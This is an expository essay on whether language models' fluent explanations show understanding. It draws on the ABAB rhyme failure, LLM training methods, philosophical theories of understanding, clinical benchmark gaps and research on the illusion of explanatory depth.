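# Does producing fluent explanations show that a language model understands?

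## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and people often ask them to explain things such as a tax rule, a diagnosis or the plot of an opera. When a person explains something clearly and correctly, listeners usually conclude that the person understands it, and schools and examiners rely on this inference. It is less clear that the inference holds for a language model.

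One example shows why the question is difficult. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked it to fill the gap so that the poem followed the scheme. The first line ended in "out", so "about" would have worked, but GPT-4o answered "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it does not.

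GPT-4o correctly defined ABAB and correctly judged the sound of the two words, but it didn't apply both when completing the poem. It may have chosen "soft" because the word echoes "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines. The first answer shows at least that the model can produce a correct definition of ABAB. It is harder to tell whether the definition also gives reason to expect that the model can write, recognise or repair such a poem. A single mistake cannot settle that, since people make mistakes too.

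### How a model comes to explain things

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which start out random. In training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable.

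Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant if the text it is given to continue is a dialogue between a user and a helpful respondent. If the user in the dialogue asks about rhyme schemes, the probable continuation is a definition of rhyme schemes.

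Further training changes which continuations a model is likely to produce. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the two main methods, which both raise the average reward for the model's responses but calculate that reward differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences among responses, scores each response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a check replaces the second model. In the simplest version, a response receives 1 if it matches a known answer and 0 if it does not. This method suits mathematics and code. An explanation of why leaves change colour has no single correct wording, so training on explanations relies more on preferences, and a rater who cannot check the facts may still prefer the text that reads better.

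Developers have also used verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The extra text lets the model break a problem into parts and compare candidate answers.

Pre-training text contains a vast number of ready-made explanations. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens by page format. Knowledge articles and tutorials made up 3.6% each, academic writing 2.7%, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, software documentation 0.6% and FAQ pages 0.4%. Together these formats accounted for 11.7% of the collection, or about 23 billion tokens. Developers often filter such collections for quality, and one widely used filter, which favours educational text, raises the combined share to about 35%. These shares only roughly indicate how much of the text is explanation,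 because a knowledge article may just list facts and a personal blog (the largest format, at 22.9%) may explain a great deal. *How2Everything* (2026) later extracted 351,000 step-by-step procedures from web pages, including some from sites such as wikiHow and Instructables.

So when GPT-4o defined ABAB, it was producing a kind of text that many people had written before. It may still have done more than recite, because learning to predict text can build a working procedure. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution. Hardly any page contains that particular product, so a model that continues the solution correctly, and does so for other pairs of numbers, needs some procedure for multiplying. There is less pressure to build a procedure where thousands of pages define a term in nearly the same words, because a model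 can predict the definition from the wording alone. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of a procedure than a correct product of two arbitrary numbers.

### Terms

A *subject explanation* is an account of how or why something in the world is so, such as "The key lifts each pin to the right height, and then the cylinder can turn." A *self-explanation* is a model's account of how it reached its own answer, such as "I chose 'soft' because it suits the quiet mood of the poem." A reader can check the first by examining a lock, but checking the second requires evidence about the computation that produced the word "soft", which the explanation itself doesn't provide.

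*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends models' explanations of their own answers. A model asked why it gave an answer offers reasons for the answer's content and no trace of its internal activity, but the paper argues that reasons are what people usually want when they ask "why did you say that?", and that human speakers can't observe their own neural machinery either. This seems a fair reply to the complaint that models cannot explain themselves at all. Still, a self-explanation can give excellent reasons for an answer without accurately reporting where the answer came from. The inference from explaining to understanding is mainly about explanations of a subject, rather than self-explanations.

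*Fluency* is how smooth, well-formed and confident a text sounds, whether or not it is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a reason for each line: the cube is white, but it looks dark once it is in the coffee; people keep it in a high cupboard; it is dry until it drops into the cup. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered "coffee bean". The sugar-cube answer is tidier prose, and its numbered points fit the riddle about as neatly as a correct answer would, so a reader can tell it is wrong only from its content.

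Explaining is one of several things a model can do with a concept. Each of the others has its own name and can be illustrated with the winter poem.

| Term | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Gives an account of how or why something is so | State which lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, and with which |
| Application | Uses the concept on a concrete case by classifying, producing or editing an example | Fill the gap so that the poem follows ABAB |
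| Discrimination | Chooses the correct answer from a set of candidates | Pick the right ending from "soft", "about" and "still" |
| Verification | Judges whether one proposed answer is correct | Say whether "soft" is a correct way to fill the gap |

The distinctions between these terms are not always sharp. Classifying a poem as ABAB or not is application, while judging someone's answer to a question about the poem is verification, but the two can look much alike in practice. GPT-4o's last reply comes close to verification, although Mancoridis and colleagues asked only about the two words, not about the rhyme scheme.

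A model can do well on one of these tasks and poorly on another, and which task it does better on varies. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), language models had to find the rhymes in poems in seven languages, and no model matched rhymeTagger, a program built for the purpose, in any of them. Some models mistook ballads, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme, for rhymed couplets, and so paired words that do not rhyme. Yet such models write rhymed verse well. The study attributes the failures to a lack of feeling for sound in systems that are skilled in written language. That may partly explain GPT-4o's errors too, but it cannot fully explain them, because GPT-4o judged "out" and "soft" correctly when asked directly.

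Giving a model a rule does not guarantee that it will apply it either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt told the model to assume that the statement was true, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. These instructions helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

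One may object that this is a failure of execution and is weak evidence about understanding. A person who understands long division still makes mistakes in long calculations. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) takes that view of a newer model, Claude 4.7 Opus, which had to write sentences in a palindromic pattern with matching word counts. The model drafted, counted and revised in a way that fitted the pattern, but two of the three pairs were still off by one word. The objection has some force there, since the errors were small and of one kind. It has less force against the rhyme example, where the task was to produce a single word.

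It also does not easily fit a result from October 2026. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* used short stories to compare two abilities, recognising a character's mental state and answering questions about behaviour and judgment that depend on it. One Llama model scored 99.4% on the first and 27.5% on the second. This was the widest gap among the models tested on that set of stories; the narrowest was 21 percentage points. The researchers could recover part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model had some of the ability it seemed to lack but did not use it unprompted.

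### Three questions that people run together

This report uses *understanding* to mean a grasp of a subject that shows in several linked abilities: explaining, applying, predicting, finding errors and answering what-if questions. Philosophers disagree about whether explaining belongs on that list. In everyday talk about AI, the word covers even more, and someone who asks whether a model understands may be asking at least three separate questions. Is the explanation true? Can the model use what it has explained? Does the model have experiences?

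Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, an article featuring several of the university's scholars, shows how easily these merge. The philosopher Cheryl Chen observes that when someone says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather and have felt rain on their skin. She holds that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the rhyme example, looks for a coherent model of the world that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from those routes had invented roads and leaps across Central Park. Chen's remark is partly about experience, while Vafa's test is wholly about use, and a system could pass or fail it whether or not it felt anything. Vafa says there is "definitely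 no consensus" on what it means for a machine to understand.

An expert can usually tell whether an explanation is true by reading it. The main difficulty is determining whether a model that gives a true explanation can also use it reliably. Whether the model has experiences is a separate question that is not considered here.

### Who needs the answer

Suppose a language learner writes "I have seen him yesterday" and a model corrects it to "I saw him yesterday", adding that "have seen" is only for actions that are still going on. The rule is false, although the correction is right, and a learner who trusts it will start avoiding sentences like "I have lost my keys". Knight (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, argues that AI feedback on language often carries the risk of explanations that look helpful but contain a basic flaw that learners and even teachers find hard to detect. A teacher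 choosing such a tool has to judge how strongly good-looking feedback on a few samples indicates that the rest of its feedback is sound.

The same judgment has higher stakes for a doctor, who needs to know whether a model that accurately describes a drug interaction when asked will also notice it in a patient's medication list when nobody has asked. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Leading models scored 84–90% on tests in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. The review did not pool these results, which come from different tests with different scoring, so part of the gap may only mean that the practical tests are harder. Its literature search also ended in August 2025, and models have improved a good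 deal since. Still, in a closer comparison from the same review, diagnostic accuracy also fell, from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the information had to come out in a conversation with the patient.

Tests for models, like tests for people, cover only some of the situations in which knowledge is used. According to *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, a study of models on clinical questions, a multiple-choice licensing exam can stand in for the situations it leaves out because people apply what they know fairly consistently. Every large model in that study reached the 60% pass mark, but the experiments still raised doubts about how the models applied their knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness afterwards.

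Scoring questions separately can widen that gap. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that most medical evaluations score isolated questions, whereas a physician makes a series of linked decisions, from symptoms to tests to treatment and follow-up. If a model answered 90% of single questions correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every step right in about 59% of five-step cases.

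## What understanding is, and whether explaining is part of it

Most philosophers distinguish understanding something from knowing a fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can learn that it is raining by opening their eyes while knowing very little about why it rains or when it will stop. To understand why it rains, they must also see how the rain depends on other things. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond knowing facts, and about whether a person who understands something must be able to put it into words.

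### Abilities, dependencies and patterns

The moral philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of p, explain p in their own words, infer p from q, and supply q when asked why p. They can also do the last two in a similar case that nobody has explained to them. Hills calls having these abilities "cognitive control". A person who accepts on trust that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy may have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect, and so lack this control. Hills requires the ability to explain in one's own words, at least in suitable circumstances, but that ability isn't sufficient because the other five matter too.

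According to James Woodward's 2003 theory, an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Stephen Grimm builds an account of understanding on this idea. His example, in *Understanding and Transparency* (2015), is a coffee cup that spills when someone's knee knocks the table. A person who understands the spill can pick out the knock from the rest of the scene, such as the music, the time of day and the colour of the cup. They can tell that the coffee would have stayed in the cup without the knock, and that different music would have changed nothing. Grimm pictures this understanding as a map of variables, with arrows for the real dependencies. Understanding a large subject, such as the US House of Representatives, means having a map with many more arrows.

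Understanding requires being able to work out how changing one variable would affect the others, if at all. Accepting that a map of these relationships is accurate, perhaps because an expert drew it, isn't enough. Grimm argues that a person can have this ability without being able to explain anything. Woodward's condition concerns what an explanation must contain, so it doesn't settle whether Grimm is right.

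Philip Kitcher argues that a science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer facts that people must accept without a reason. Newton's laws, for example, cover falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets. Daniel Wilkenfeld has restated this idea in terms of data compression. On his account, people understand a subject better when they can generate more useful information from a compact representation of it. Explaining has a larger role in Kitcher's account, because he takes explanations to be arguments, while Wilkenfeld also allows for a representation that is useful for guiding action. On both accounts, a single correct explanation is not enough for understanding, since someone could memorise a sentence about the tides that explains only the tides.

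### Explanations without understanding, and understanding without words

In a much-discussed case from Duncan Pritchard, which Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, a family comes home to find its house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The chief is right, and the boy believes him and can repeat the explanation to his friends. Pritchard holds that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, since he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

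Grimm thinks whether the boy understands depends on what he does with the information. If he just accepts it, he is in much the same position as a parrot. If he sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little, and the chief, who can say what was wrong with the wiring, understands more. Similarly, a cook whose eyes water can understand that the onions, not the colour of the cook's shirt, are the cause. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if understanding required the chemistry, one could also demand the physics beneath it, and most everyday understanding would no longer count as understanding.

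Reciting an explanation is not enough for understanding on any of these accounts. A student who has memorized an explanation may be no better off than the boy, even if the student's text is far longer. In Hills's example, someone accepts from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. This person may not know what to say about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, and a more eloquent statement of the original reason would not help.

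Alan Turing considered the same problem in 1950, in the paper that proposed the Turing test. He noted that examiners already use this sort of questioning in oral examinations, or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions the writer of a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. In nearly every question, the examiner changes one thing and asks what follows, so a speech prepared in advance is of little use. Turing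 doubted that a critic who heard sustained answers of this quality from a machine would still call it an easy contrivance.

The opposite case is a person who understands but can't explain. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson counts the exemplary car mechanic, along with the scientist and the musician, as someone who understands. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Suppose such a mechanic is asked how they knew that the fuel pump was failing and can only say that it sounded wrong. This would be an instance of Michael Polanyi's claim, which Kirsh (2009) cites in *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit*, that we usually know more than we can say.

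In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability that people can show by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. The more kinds of failure a person can repair, the better they understand the machine. By this standard, a mechanic who can repair engines but struggles to explain them still understands engines. Ylikoski requires explanation only in science, because scientists have to communicate what they know.

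Pritchard and Linda Zagzebski resist this. A chicken sexer, who sorts male chicks from female ones, may know which is which without being able to say how. Zagzebski finds it much less plausible that someone could understand the US Civil War without being able to explain it or describe how its elements depend on one another.

Grimm replies by citing young children and animals. Infants of 7 to 10 months look longer when a beanbag flies out from behind a screen and there turns out to be nobody behind it who could have thrown the beanbag. Two- and three-year-olds can work out which blocks make a machine play music, and whether shape, colour or size is responsible. Rats can tell events that merely occur together from events that cause one another. None of them could state the dependencies they seem to grasp. Grimm allows that one could call this a lower grade of understanding and reserve the higher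 grade for those who can give reasons, but says that people who do so are valuing the ability to be articulate, which is not the same as understanding.

The infants are weaker evidence than the mechanic, because a long look could come from one narrow expectation, while the mechanic copes with unfamiliar engines. The Civil War example may seem convincing mainly because nobody can repair or rerun a war, so people can do little with their understanding of it except talk. Whether understanding requires explaining seems to depend on what else a person can do with the subject. People who understand something can typically explain it, and for some subjects this may be nearly essential.

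### The Chinese room and the giant lookup table

Two famous thought experiments suggest that even perfect answers in a viva would not show that a machine understands. In John Searle's, from 1980, a man who reads only English sits in a room with a rulebook. Questions in Chinese arrive through a slot. By following the book, the man writes replies that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. Searle later set out the argument in three premises:

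1. A program works on symbols purely by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The room supports the third premise, because the man has everything a program could give him and still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. Hilary Putnam made a similar point with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Harvard's article says Putnam thought most people would deny that the ant had made an image of Churchill, since it would need to know about him to do so.

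The best-known response is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one component and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders say that his head would then contain two systems, and that we can't infer anything about the other from the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese. It is hard to see what could settle this. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that the systems reply gives no way to locate or measure the understanding, so Searle can always respond that it isn't real understanding.

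That paper examines the rulebook instead. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list all the answers and must contain a general method for multiplying. Searle could accept this and still deny that the book understands. The argument also applies only where one can specify what counts as a correct answer.

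Searle assumes that the Chinese room's replies are faultless. If the room could also apply ideas, make predictions and find errors in Chinese, it would understand in the working sense of having several linked abilities. Searle argues that it would still lack something beyond those abilities. His thought experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a machine that explains well will fail at other tasks.

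Ned Block's 1981 example bears more directly on testing. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so in principle programmers could write down every sensible one. A machine could then find each reply by looking up what had been said so far. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but it would only be repeating what the programmers had thought of. Block concludes that sensible replies don't guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them.

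Such a table would be impossibly large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* considers 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. That gives 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, entries of about 1,300 bits each, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, and Block needs only the sensible ones, but even ten sensible choices at each word would give 10¹⁰⁰ conversations.

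Block's point concerns what is possible in principle, so no number can refute it. The size does change what a tester may conclude in practice, because any real system that gets through long and varied questioning must produce its answers more economically than by looking up whole conversations. The same paper proposes a measure of this economy,

*I* = log *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* is the length of its complete description. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. A procedure for multiplying keeps the same length however long the numbers get, so its score rises without limit. The paper calls the first memorising and the second knowing, which comes close to Wilkenfeld's idea of compression. One odd consequence is that a circuit that adds correctly doesn't "know"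 addition, because longer numbers need more hardware.

The size argument is weaker for explanations, because a system can store the common answers and compute the rest. A language model that cannot be a lookup table overall may still behave like one when it defines an ABAB rhyme.

### The feeling of understanding

People often judge an explanation by whether it gives them a feeling of understanding. The philosopher of science J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor guide to the truth. As Ylikoski summarises the argument, people tend to be overconfident, and this often influences their sense of having understood. Carl Hempel had already warned in the 1960s that an answer can clear up someone's confusion and still be inadequate for science. Conspiracy theories, for instance, give some people a rich sense of understanding.

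De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, read Trout as dismissing understanding itself as irrelevant or even dangerous to the pursuit of knowledge, and defended a pragmatic conception of it. He considers the feeling of understanding neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A rejoinder, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022), calls de Regt's reading of Trout a fundamental misinterpretation. The two positions may be closer than the exchange suggests, since de Regt's distinction lets one accept that the feeling misleads people and still value the ability to understand.

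Ylikoski instead objects that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations, and that other researchers have disputed the evidence for a general overconfidence bias. Ylikoski agrees that the feeling of understanding is fallible, based on experiments specifically about explanations, but also thinks it is useful because it helps people recognize when they know enough to stop searching. When a language model writes the explanation, the feeling belongs to the reader, so even if it correctly indicates that the reader has understood something, it provides little evidence about the model.

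### Whether the word applies to language models

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sort current views into three camps. One camp, which they call "anthropomorphisers" and which includes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, applies cognitive terms to models freely. The case for doing so is partly that models can answer questions they have presumably never seen. Keyon Vafa's example in the Harvard article is the question of how to order a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that they balance on top of one another, which language models answer correctly. If a correct answer from a child would count as a sign of understanding, it seems arbitrary to discount one from a model.

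The "deflationists", who include Emily Bender and Gary Marcus, hold that we should describe language models in statistical and mathematical terms. One can describe everything a model computes without the word "understand". The word can also lead people to expect from a model whatever they would expect from a person who spoke equally well. Anyone who relied on GPT-4o to complete an ABAB poem because it could define the rhyme scheme would have made that mistake.

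A third camp thinks the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann say that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos comes close to it in the Harvard article, where he foresees specialised models that identify cures for rare diseases even if they don't know what a disease is. He says this would certainly be useful, whether or not it counts as understanding.

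Queloz and Beckmann reject all three views. They describe a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model in a perplexing case and has to decide whether to trust it. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough reason to trust it, because a model can reach that score with shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The model's record on similar cases would help, but she can't tell which cases are similar without knowing the causes of the disease, which she is still trying to find out. If she decides to trust only pattern-matching that follows the causal structure of the disease, she is distinguishing understanding from parroting, even if she doesn't use those words.

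This works well against the view that the question is idle, since the doctor can't avoid it. It works less well against the deflationists, who can agree that some pattern-matching tracks causes and still decline to call it understanding, which leaves a disagreement mostly about a word. Queloz and Beckmann object to the anthropomorphisers that the everyday concept of understanding assumes that someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict, diagnose and control it. They consider this assumption largely reliable for people but unreliable for models, and they propose a revised concept based on a model's internal circuitry.

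### What a tester should look for

The accounts of Hills, Woodward, Grimm, Kitcher and Wilkenfeld differ, but they suggest much the same test. The tester changes the case and checks whether the answers change when they should and otherwise stay the same.

The boy whose house burned down could repeat the chief's explanation perfectly and still get three questions wrong. Would the house have burned if the wiring had been sound? Would a lightning rod have saved it? Should the neighbours, whose wiring is just as old and in the same condition, be worried? Woodward and Grimm would look for a "no" to the first two, since the fire depended on the wiring and had nothing to do with lightning. Hills would add the neighbours' house as a similar case that nobody has explained to the boy. Kitcher and Wilkenfeld would expect him to get all three answers from one idea, that bad wiring can start fires, without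 any further facts about the fire. The answers also have to fit together. If he blames the wiring but thinks a lightning rod would have saved the house, he has not connected the two.

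## What people discover when they try to explain

The boy whose house burned down might not notice how little he understood until someone questioned him. People can also find such gaps by themselves when they try to explain something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand a mechanism until they try to explain it.

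### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used a crossbow as the example, with pictures and sample explanations for low (1), middling (4) and high (7) understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* compares a 7 to a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 to a vague image. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a can opener and a zipper.

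Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next, and rated themselves again. They also answered a diagnostic question about each item, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. For example, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber in their version of the procedure, reported in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Participants then rated themselves again, read a short expert account, and rated how well they had understood the item beforehand. Finally, they rated how well they understood it now, which separated what they had known from what the expert account had just taught them.

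The ratings fell as people went through these steps, and many participants were surprised by their own ignorance. Other researchers later calculated the drop in two of the 2002 experiments as *d* = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating after explaining would have been at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before. That is a moderate drop, and the two sets of ratings overlap a good deal.

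Rozenblit and Keil repeated the procedure with other kinds of knowledge. People who rated how well they knew the capitals of countries or the plots of films lowered their ratings much less when they had to name the capitals or recount the plots. Ratings didn't drop for procedures, such as baking a cake. General overconfidence should have inflated all these ratings, so it can't be the whole explanation.

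The pattern appears early in life. In 2004 Candice Mills and Keil asked children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade to rate how well they understood devices and then explain them. The second and fourth graders clearly lowered their ratings after explaining the devices, but not after explaining procedures.

### Why visible parts mislead

Keil suggested four reasons for the illusion, which Ylikoski summarises. First, people rarely give explanations, so they have little record of past success or failure. Second, they don't clearly know what a complete explanation would contain, whereas anyone asked for the capital of Peru knows that the answer is one name. Third, mechanisms have levels, so a driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that they also understand the brake lines and pads.

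The remaining reason is that people may mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for what they remember about it. Someone looking at a can opener can see which part turns which, but they must rely on memory when they write an explanation without it. Rozenblit and Keil therefore expected people to overrate their understanding most on devices whose parts are easy to see.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reports that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. But these devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand than a device like a television, which has many hidden parts.

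Almost all of a bicycle's working parts are visible, but people still make mistakes when they try to draw them. In a 2006 study that Zemla and Corral cite, Rebecca Lawson gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing pieces of the frame. Of 81 people who were not cycling experts, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

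Poor drawing skills don't explain these errors, because 40% of the same people still made at least one mistake when they were asked to choose the correct bicycle from four pictures. Lawson told a second group of 94 people beforehand to think about what the pedals and chain do, and their error rates were no lower. Among 68 keen cyclists, only 9% made a drawing error. Regular cycling seems to help a great deal, though people who like machinery may also be more likely to take up cycling.

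Lawson learned more from the drawings than the people who made them did. In the first group, the average self-rating was 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it, though some participants remarked on how little they knew. A person can draw a chain around both wheels without hesitating or realizing it is wrong. Trying to explain or draw something shows people a gap in their knowledge only if they get stuck or notice a mistake.

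### What the drop measures

The illusion of explanatory depth is a drop between two ratings people give their own understanding, one before they write an explanation and one after. The usual reading is that the first rating was too high and writing the explanation corrected it. The second rating might be lower for several other reasons.

People may be answering a different question the first time they rate their understanding. "How well do you understand how a zipper works?" could mean how well they can use one, or how well they know what its parts do. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, who explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Some got Rozenblit and Keil's original instructions, and the others were told to rate how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. The second group's ratings fell much less (*d* = 0.60 for the difference between the groups),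 and for the pump the illusion disappeared. The combined analysis treated each student's ratings of the two objects as if they came from different people, which overstates the evidence, but the difference was still statistically significant for each object separately.

Zemla and Corral lowered people's ratings of their own understanding without asking them to explain anything. They showed 329 students photographs of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half of the students saw the devices whole, and half saw them with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Exposing the parts lowered the rating for 40 of the 41 devices. In a second experiment, true-or-false questions about mechanisms lowered ratings more than questions about functions did, even though nobody told the students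 whether their answers were right.

This result seems to conflict with Keil's idea about visible parts, since seeing the parts made people less confident. But the two may be compatible. People see a bicycle's parts in place, where they seem to make sense, while six loose pieces of a stapler remind them that someone has to know how the pieces fit together. Nobody seems to have directly compared pictures of assembled objects with pictures of loose parts.

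Confusion between function and mechanism can't explain the whole illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The drop was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor. Their participants had also studied the crossbow examples before rating anything, so they had been shown what kind of understanding the scale measured. But Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the same examples, and their more specific instructions still made a large difference. The confusion probably matters more than Rozenblit and Keil thought, at least for simple devices.

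A related proposal is that people think abstractly when they first rate their understanding and concretely once they have to explain. In 2010 Adam Alter and colleagues found a smaller illusion of understanding when they asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when they asked how the pen works. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) examined the statistics behind the earlier findings on abstract thinking and judged those findings to be weak evidence.

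Another problem for the usual reading is that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand things they haven't explained. In 2023 Ethan Meyers and colleagues had each participant explain one item and then rate their understanding of six, including five they hadn't explained. Ratings fell for those five too, even when they came from a different domain. Struggling to explain a zipper can't reveal anything specific about how snow forms. It may teach people that they are poor judges of their own understanding, or just make them feel less clever briefly.

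Wilson had people rate their understanding of twelve devices and explain six of them. Ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. When participants returned a week later, the correction had partly lasted, both for devices they had explained and for new ones. A bad mood is unlikely to last a week, so people seem to have learned something about themselves. Roeder's dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, also argues that people inflate their self-ratings in more than one domain. Wilson, however, considers the dissertation's findings on transfer unclear, partly because one of the items in the follow-up experiments was a procedure.

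Some of the drop may not come from producing an explanation. In two of Meyers's experiments, a control group copied out a ready-made explanation instead of writing one, and their ratings also fell, though less than those of people who wrote their own. In an earlier study, Johnson and colleagues found a smaller drop when people only reflected on whether they could explain something. An experiment without such a comparison group will therefore overstate the effect of writing.

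Wilson also raises regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people are tested again. Someone who gives a zipper a 7 partly by chance will probably rate it lower next time, while someone who gives it a 1 by chance will probably rate it higher. Unless the experimenter picks items that people rated highly, these changes should roughly cancel out, so regression can distort individual results without explaining why the average falls.

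Even a genuine correction measures a change in self-assessment, not understanding. Suppose two people know equally little about zippers. The first rates their own understanding at 6, tries to explain how a zipper works, and drops to 2. The second starts at 2 and stays there. An engineer who designs zippers stays at 7 throughout. Neither the engineer's rating nor the second person's drops, although only the engineer understands zippers.

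For this reason Körner and colleagues added an outside standard. In the first of their three studies, participants rated 19 items, explained three and rated those three again. Five trained judges scored the explanations on the same 7-point scale, so the researchers could compare what people thought they knew with what they managed to write. Before the ratings, participants imagined either choosing a flatmate, to make them feel powerful, or urgently needing a room in an unattractive flat, to make them feel powerless. Across the three studies, with 607 participants in total, power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion. This gives some support to treating the two as different.

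The size of the drop also varies from person to person. It tends to be smaller in people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, the tempting answer is that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Gaviria and Corredor reasoned that people with little attention to spare should overrate their understanding more. They asked Colombian students how well they understood events in their country's history, while some of the students had to remember patterns of dots and strings of syllables under time pressure. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, but in a later exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion. This is suggestive at most, since the researchers had not planned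 that analysis and weaker memory may go along with many other things.

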